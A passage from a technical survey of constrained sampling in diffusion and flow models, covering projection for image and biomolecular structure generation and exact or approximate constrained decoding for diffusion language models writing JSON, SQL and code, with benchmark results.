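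At a guidance strength of 5, all 3,000 images in the red-pixel test were valid, which is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 1,000. But stronger guidance also moved the images further from real ones. FID, the usual measure of this distance, rose from 48.8 at a strength of 2 to 58.2 at 5 and 93.1 at 15, compared with 48.4 for rejection sampling. Small molecules showed a similar trade-off under a filter for drug-like properties. Raising the strength from 0 to 50 increased the valid share from 54.3% to 99.5%, but the share of distinct molecules fell from 98.0% to 63.2%.

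Guidance saves the most computation when valid samples are rare. Under a stricter red-pixel rule, 1.7% of the base model's images were valid, compared with at least 95.5% of guided images. Guided sampling took 53 to 55 times less computation per valid image than rejection sampling, not counting training. Checking each finished image and discarding the failures, as GUARD does with text, would restore the guarantee that every returned image is valid and would require about 5% more draws. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much larger image generator, guidance raised the share of grayscale images only from 7.2% to 60.0%, so the check would discard two images in five.

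### Projecting at every step or only at the end

Projection requires a way to find the nearest permitted point, but no estimate of future validity. Finding that point is easiest when the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a convex set also includes its boundary, it has exactly one nearest point. For half-lines, boxes and balls, a simple formula gives that point exactly, apart from rounding. More complicated convex sets may require an iterative solver, which can return a point slightly outside the set if it stops early.

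Rules against overlapping atoms aren't convex. Two atoms on a line can be in either order, but halfway between those two arrangements they are in the same place. A solver may therefore settle on a permitted arrangement that isn't the nearest, or fail to find any permitted arrangement.

Even an easy arrangement can take many corrections. Suppose three atoms on a line are at 0, 1 and 2, and neighbors must be at least 1.5 apart. A program pushes each overlapping pair apart by the missing distance, half for each atom. The middle atom gets equal pushes from both sides and doesn't move, while each outer atom moves outward by 0.25. The gaps are now 1.25, which is still too small. Each further pass halves the overlap, which is about 0.0005 after ten passes and never reaches exactly zero.

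In 2024, Christopher, Baek and Fioretto introduced projected diffusion models, which project the sample after every step. *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) credits them with showing that projecting only the finished sample can move it far from the distribution of the training data.

Projecting at every step can give a much better distribution if the sampler keeps adding noise. In the normal example, a sampler that takes many tiny noisy steps at a fixed noise level and projects after each one behaves as if there were a wall at 2. Its samples approach the conditional distribution as the steps get smaller and more numerous. If projection moves two of a flow model's samples to the same point, they stay together because the model adds no noise to separate them.

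Li and colleagues argue that projecting at every step is too restrictive, because only the finished sample has to obey the rule and forcing an unfinished one to obey it may rule out better results. Their method, HardFlow, adds small corrections to a flow model's velocity and requires only the final sample to obey the rule. It looks for corrections that optimize an objective, which can penalize large corrections and reward desirable samples.

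Solving for the whole path at once would be slow because there is a correction for every coordinate at every step, so HardFlow solves a smaller problem at each step. It predicts the finished sample from the current one, finds a nearby prediction that satisfies the constraint, and calculates the change that would lead to it. Li and colleagues report that HardFlow satisfied constraints more reliably and produced better samples than earlier methods in robot planning, the control of physical systems and image editing.

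However, making a small correction to each path doesn't produce the conditional distribution. In the normal example, the smallest correction to any path that would end below 2 makes it end at exactly 2. Without an added reward, the ideal version of HardFlow would therefore put 97.7% of its samples at 2, just as projecting the finished samples does.

### Molecules with overlapping atoms

Biologists use diffusion models to predict how proteins and other molecules fit together, but the predicted structures often contain overlapping atoms. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) correct this by projection in two existing models, Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*. At each of the last 40 of 200 steps, the model predicts the finished structure, and the program adjusts this prediction before the model continues. The program pushes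 apart the atoms in up to 200 of the worst overlaps between separate chains of atoms. In Boltz-2, this moves no atom by more than 0.45 ångströms, less than a third of a typical carbon-carbon bond length. A second correction repairs bond lengths, angles, flat rings and left- or right-handed arrangements in small molecules.

The timing matters because earlier steps add enough noise to erase the corrections. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues compared several versions on 134 difficult prediction targets, each a complex or a single molecule. LDDT measures agreement with the experimental structure on a scale from 0 to 1.

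| When the program projects | Targets with a valid structure | LDDT |
|---|---|---|
| During the last 40 steps | 100% | 0.81 |
| Only during the earlier, noisy steps | 2% | 0.81 |
| Once, on the finished structure | 22% | 0.81 |
| Repeatedly, on the finished structure | 90% | 0.79 |

During the last 40 steps, the model undoes most of each correction. In four CASP16 targets with many overlaps, its next prediction restored about 92% of the overlap that projection had just removed. But the small reductions that remained added up, and the total overlap in the model's own predictions fell by 80% over the 40 steps. Without projection, it rose by 12%.

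On the largest benchmark, with 541 targets, Boltz-2 produced a valid structure for 60.8% of targets without projection and 100% with it. LDDT was 0.831 in both cases. The median time per structure was 13.0 seconds without projection and 13.5 with it. Boltz-2x, which guides the same model with physical penalties and compares several candidates, also reached 100% but took 28.8 seconds. It ran out of memory on nine targets across the benchmarks. On two other targets, its five structures converged on a wrong position for the small molecule. The smallest error among the five rose from 0.31 to 3.71 ångströms on one target and from 1.37 to 11.16 on the other.

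Projection gave 100% validity on all five benchmarks, covering 957 targets, but a target counts as a success if at least one of its five structures is valid, so the score doesn't show that a single structure is almost always valid. Even if each structure failed independently 20% of the time, all five would fail for only about one target in 3,100, and there would be a 74% chance that all 957 targets succeeded. When Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues examined 20 individual projected structures from four targets, 19 had no overlaps by the benchmark's standard.

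They state that the method doesn't guarantee validity. It corrects a limited number of overlaps by a limited amount, and the sampler takes another step after each correction. To help make up for this, the program tries to keep atoms at least 85% of the sum of their radii apart, while the benchmark requires only 75%. The benchmark tests the same kinds of error that the program corrects, so a structure can pass with other faults, such as badly twisted bonds.

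### Rules that require exact equality

A rule such as "these two numbers must be equal" causes a different problem, because samples from a continuous base model satisfy it with probability zero. Rejection sampling would never finish, and the formula for the conditional distribution divides by Z, which is zero. The lowest possible KL divergence from the base model, log(1/Z), is infinite, so minimizing it doesn't identify a closest valid distribution.

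The usual solution is to allow a small error and see what happens as it shrinks to zero, but the answer depends on how one measures the error. Suppose X and Y are independent standard normal variables and the rule is X = Y. One program accepts pairs whose difference is at most ε, and another accepts pairs whose ratio is within ε of 1. As ε shrinks, both sets of accepted pairs close in on the line X = Y, but they give different distributions:

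| What the program limits | Density of X as ε approaches zero | Probability that X is between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The difference, X − Y | Proportional to exp(−x²) | 52% |
| The ratio, X/Y | Proportional to \|x\| × exp(−x²) | 22% |

The second program accepts fewer pairs near zero because a fixed error in the ratio allows only a tiny difference between X and Y there. Neither distribution is more correct, because "the conditional distribution given X = Y" has no single meaning until someone chooses how to approach the line. This is called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

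Projection can still enforce the rule. It moves each pair to the nearest point on the line, replacing both numbers with their average. Here this gives the first of the two distributions, because the numbers are independent normal variables with equal variance. In general, projection doesn't match either limit.

Guo and colleagues' theorem requires Z to be positive, so it doesn't apply to exact equality. A developer can make Z positive by allowing a specified error. If X and Y may differ by up to 0.01, Z is 0.0056 and rejection sampling needs about 177 draws on average. If they may differ by only 0.001, it needs about 1,770. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues similarly allow each bond a range of lengths instead of one exact value.

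## Text written in any order: exact steps that do not make an exact whole

Diffusion models can also write text. Most diffusion language models use blanks where image models use noise. They start with a fixed number of blank positions and fill them in any order over many steps. Each step goes as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and the partly filled text. For every blank, it gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
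2. The program draws a token for each blank, independently of the others.
3. It keeps some of these tokens and turns the other positions back into blanks. The model LLaDA keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities, while Dream fills the positions where its predictions are least uncertain.

A left-to-right model runs once for every token, but a diffusion model can fill in several tokens per step. In the function-calling tests described below, the diffusion model filled 256 positions in 128 steps.

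### Gaps between fixed pieces

Token masking doesn't work here because the program chooses several tokens at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a rule that accepts only real numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a dot can go in either position. A program that checks each position separately can therefore write the invalid "..".

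Filling one blank at a time avoids such clashes, but an ordinary parser reads from left to right and can't get past the first blank. In *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) instead ask whether any valid text contains all the fixed pieces in the right order. They build an automaton that accepts every text with those pieces in order and anything in between, then check whether the grammar allows any of these texts. If it allows none, the program rejects the new token.

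Methods that constrain text written in any order can keep their checks fast by letting each gap hold any number of tokens, but this can lead to a dead end. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a C program in which the model has written "for (" followed by two blanks. If the model puts a closing bracket in the second blank, only one blank remains inside the brackets, but a "for" statement needs two semicolons there, which usually take two tokens. The check still accepts the bracket because it ignores the size of the gap.

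LAVE fills the gaps in an unfinished program with tokens drawn from the model's predictions and gives the result to an ordinary parser. It accepts a new token if at least one of these trial fillings can still lead to a valid program. In a test on C++ programs with about a fifth of their tokens blanked out, ten trial fillings were enough to find a valid one 98.1% of the time with Dream and 97.3% with LLaDA. When all ten fail, the only mistake LAVE can make is to reject a good token.

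### Drawing a complete valid text at every step

Dang and Ermon's method avoids trial and error when a finite automaton can check the rule. At each step, it draws a complete valid text from the model's predictions, then keeps only some of the tokens. The kept tokens always have at least one valid completion because they come from a valid text.

The method relies on a table for each segment of the text. For a segment and two automaton states s and s′, let T(s → s′) be the total probability that independently drawn tokens take the automaton from s to s′. For a single position, this is the sum of the probabilities of the tokens that make that move. The program then combines neighboring segments:

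T(s → s′) = Σ T_left(s → m) × T_right(m → s′)

The sum runs over every state m that the automaton could be in where the segments meet. Segments of one token combine into segments of two, then four, and so on. Once the program has a table for the whole text, it works back down:

1. It chooses an accepting final state with probability proportional to T for the whole text.
2. It chooses the state at the midpoint, with probability proportional to T_left × T_right.
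3. It splits both halves in the same way until only single positions remain.
4. At each position, it draws a token that makes the required move, in proportion to the model's probabilities.

For example, suppose a text has four letters, each equally likely to be A or B, and must contain at least one A. The automaton needs two states, "no A yet" and "A seen". The first half contains no A with probability 1/4, and the second half contains at least one with probability 3/4, so the probability of both is 3/16. The total probability of a valid text is 15/16, so the program should choose "no A yet" at the midpoint one time in five. This is correct, since 3 of the 15 valid texts begin with BB.

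The sampling is exact because the two halves affect each other only through the state at the midpoint. Once the program has chosen that state, it can fill each half separately. The probability of producing a given text is the product of the probabilities of all the program's choices. The intermediate sums cancel in that product, leaving the text's probability under the step's predictions divided by the total probability of all valid texts.

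For L positions and S states, combining the tables takes time proportional to L × S³, plus the time to sort the vocabulary by state. An ordinary backward pass needs only L × S², but it must process the positions one after another. The segment method needs about log₂ L rounds, or eight for 256 positions, and a graphics processor can do the work within each round in parallel. On 200 function-calling tasks, Dream took 24.3 seconds per answer without constraints, 51.9 with the backward pass and 25.4 with the segment method.

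These are some of the results for Dream-7B with greedy decoding and with random sampling, as the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Greedy, no rule | Greedy, with rule | Random, no rule | Random, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 63.9 | 71.5 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| Function calls in Python | 22.4 | 69.7 | 2.8 | 67.8 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 36.4 | 92.4 | 4.7 | 91.9 |
| Database queries | 52.7 | 53.0 | 15.5 | 52.1 |
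| Math word problems | 39.9 | 40.2 | 15.0 | 38.0 |

The rule helped most when the model could solve the problem but got the format wrong. In Sudoku, for example, the automaton stopped the model from overwriting the digits given in the puzzle, though it didn't check rows or columns. With greedy decoding, 28% of the unconstrained database queries broke the rule, yet making every query valid raised the share of correct answers by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the invalid queries were probably wrong in other ways too. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the method scored 100%, but there the automaton accepted only calculations that reached the target number.

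The rule also changes the order in which the program fills the blanks, because the program keeps the tokens that are most probable among valid texts. When Dang and Ermon used the model's original probabilities to choose which tokens to keep, the greedy score for Python function calls fell from 69.7% to 61.5%.

For database queries, a nondeterministic automaton was used because a deterministic one would have been too large. Queries with many accepting paths therefore appear too often, even within a single step.

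### The most probable valid text

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) also uses an automaton, but it looks for the single most probable valid text under the step's predictions. It goes through the positions in order and records only the most probable way to reach each automaton state. In effect, it replaces the sums in a backward pass with maximums.

Suresh and colleagues describe this as "distribution-preserving", which is misleading. If a rule allows only two texts, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, exact sampling returns the first 60% of the time, while DINGO returns it every time. DINGO's guarantee is also weaker than that of Dang and Ermon's method. It ensures only that the output is the beginning of some valid text, because a model that writes in blocks may continue in the next block. If no block follows, the output can be incomplete.

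In the experiments, however, every DINGO output was valid. On math problems with symbolic answers, LLaDA-8B-Instruct was right 19% of the time without constraints, 27% with a mask applied from left to right, and 32% with DINGO. On JSON tasks, 85% of Dream-7B-Instruct's outputs fitted the schema without constraints, 30% with the mask, and 100% with DINGO. Suresh and colleagues attribute the drop with the mask partly to unfinished objects.

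### Rules that link distant positions

An automaton's state has to record everything earlier in the text that a later part depends on. If a text must list k multiple-choice answers, each with four options, and then repeat them in the same order, any automaton needs at least 4^k states. For ten answers, that is about a million.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, link the matching positions directly. Each answer and its copy need only a table of 16 possible pairs, however many answers there are. The program can combine these links with an automaton that enforces the format. They tested this on JSON records in which an action had to refer to users declared earlier in the record. With the automaton alone, 64% to 73% of the records contained a broken reference, but none did with the combined method.

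Across nine tasks, every output obeyed every rule, and enforcing the rules added at most 6.9% to the running time. When too many positions depend on each other, the tables become too large and the program does not start. This happened on 110 of 1,483 puzzles about placing queens on a chessboard. Completion is therefore not guaranteed, but the user knows when the program has not run.

### Why exact steps can still give the wrong frequencies

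All these methods treat the blanks as independent, because the model predicts each one separately. Suppose a model writes two letters. In its training data, AA and BB each appear 45% of the time, and AB and BA each 5%. The rule requires at least one A.

| Pair | In the data | Exact conditioning | Both letters in one step | One letter per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 45% | 82% | 33% | 60% |
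| AB | 5% | 9% | 33% | 7% |
| BA | 5% | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| BB | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Exact conditioning gives AA a probability of 0.45/0.55, or 82%. But each letter on its own is A half the time, so a program that fills both blanks at once treats all four pairs as equally likely. After it removes BB, AA has a probability of only 33%.

This error arises because the generator's distribution differs from the data's, not because of the rule. Without the rule, the program would still write each pair 25% of the time, so 33% is the correct conditional probability for a generator that fills both blanks at once. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that even perfect predictions for each position leave an error equal to the total correlation, the KL divergence of the true joint distribution from the independent predictions. In this example, it is 0.37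 nats, or 0.53 bits.

A program can't calculate this error from the separate predictions, because each letter would still be A half the time if the two were independent and the error were zero. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) estimated the error for four diffusion language models. On a subset of cases, the estimates ranked groups of positions in much the same order as the exact error did, but on prose they were typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits too low. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the model's attention between positions as a rough sign of how strongly they depend on each other.

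Filling one blank at a time removes this error from unconstrained text, but applying the rule then introduces another. In the first step, the program draws AA, AB or BA with equal probability and keeps only the first letter. That letter is A two times in three, when it should be A 91% of the time. The program then runs the model again with the first letter filled in. After an A, the model produces another A 90% of the time, so AA ends up with a probability of 60%.

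The program chooses B too often at the start because the first step's predictions give a 50% probability that an A will follow, but that probability is only 10% once the B is in place. *Twist, Don't Tilt* proves that the bias is a product of ratios between these two kinds of probability, one ratio for each step. Here the ratio is 0.5/0.1, so BA is five times too likely relative to AA.

The paper's remedy, TWISTER, is a particle method that divides each draft's weight by this ratio. In the example, drafts that begin with B keep a fifth of their weight. With enough drafts, this brings the share that begins with A to the correct 91%. The program already calculates both numbers in the ratio while drawing valid texts, so it can compute the weights efficiently.

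Su and Zhang measured how much the frequencies change between the first step and the finished text. On an arithmetic task, the total variation distance was 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.13 to 0.22 from sampling noise alone. This distance doesn't measure how far the finished texts were from the correct conditional distribution, because later steps can also correct errors. In the two-letter example, filling the blanks one at a time halves the distance from the correct distribution, from 0.48 to 0.24.

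### Hard checks and graded penalties for code

An automaton can check a program's format, but not whether the program works or is secure. A diffusion model predicts a token for every blank at each step, so other software can examine a rough draft of the whole program before the model finishes. Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) use these drafts in CDC, the method they present in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*. CDC has one version for making programs work and another for making them secure.

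A working program must compile and pass its tests, which is a hard requirement. But a pass/fail result doesn't show which tokens to change, so Shao and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 59,000 examples to predict a score from 0 to 1 based on the share of tests a program would pass. If the predicted score is too low, CDC finds the tokens that affect it most. It then adjusts the diffusion model's predictions to reduce

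KL(new predictions ‖ original predictions) + penalties for a low score

This is a soft penalty, since the KL term discourages large changes. CDC can also turn the suspect tokens back into blanks so that the model rewrites them.

The security version uses a static analyzer, which looks for vulnerabilities without running the code. When the analyzer finds unsafe code, CDC replaces it with blanks. If a safety check is missing, CDC inserts new blanks where the check should go. It also adds a note about the problem to the model's prompt.

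They tested both versions with Dream-Coder 7B. The table gives the percentage of programs that met each requirement:

| Requirement | Benchmark | Without CDC | With CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | HumanEval-X C++ | 67.1 | 79.3 |
| Passes all tests | HumanEval-X C++ | 34.1 | 65.2 |
| Passes all tests | MBPP-C++ | 27.7 | 59.2 |
| Works and is secure | CWEval | 12.0 | 34.3 |
| Works and is secure | LLMSecEval+ | 14.7 | 24.7 |

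On HumanEval-X, the first version took 1.89 times as long as ordinary generation. Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because generating two programs and choosing the better one gained only 3.1 points. Most of the benefit came from rewriting tokens, which added 16.5 points on its own. The penalty alone added 6.1 points, and using both added 31.1. The security version increased the running time by only 2% to 6%.

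With the same model on HumanEval-X, Mündler and colleagues' grammar method lowered the share of programs that compiled, from 67.1% to 61.6%. A program can follow the grammar and still fail to compile, for example because it uses an undeclared variable.

Shao and colleagues describe compiling and passing tests and security checks as hard constraints, but CDC only makes programs more likely to satisfy them. Each version can intervene only a limited number of times, after which the model finishes the program with no further rewriting. CDC doesn't discard a finished program that fails. About a fifth of its HumanEval-X programs didn't compile, and 58% of its CWEval programs failed the security tests.

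A final check would stop the failures from reaching the user, but some requests would then get no program. Even with CDC, ten attempts produced no working program for 16.5% of the HumanEval-X tasks.
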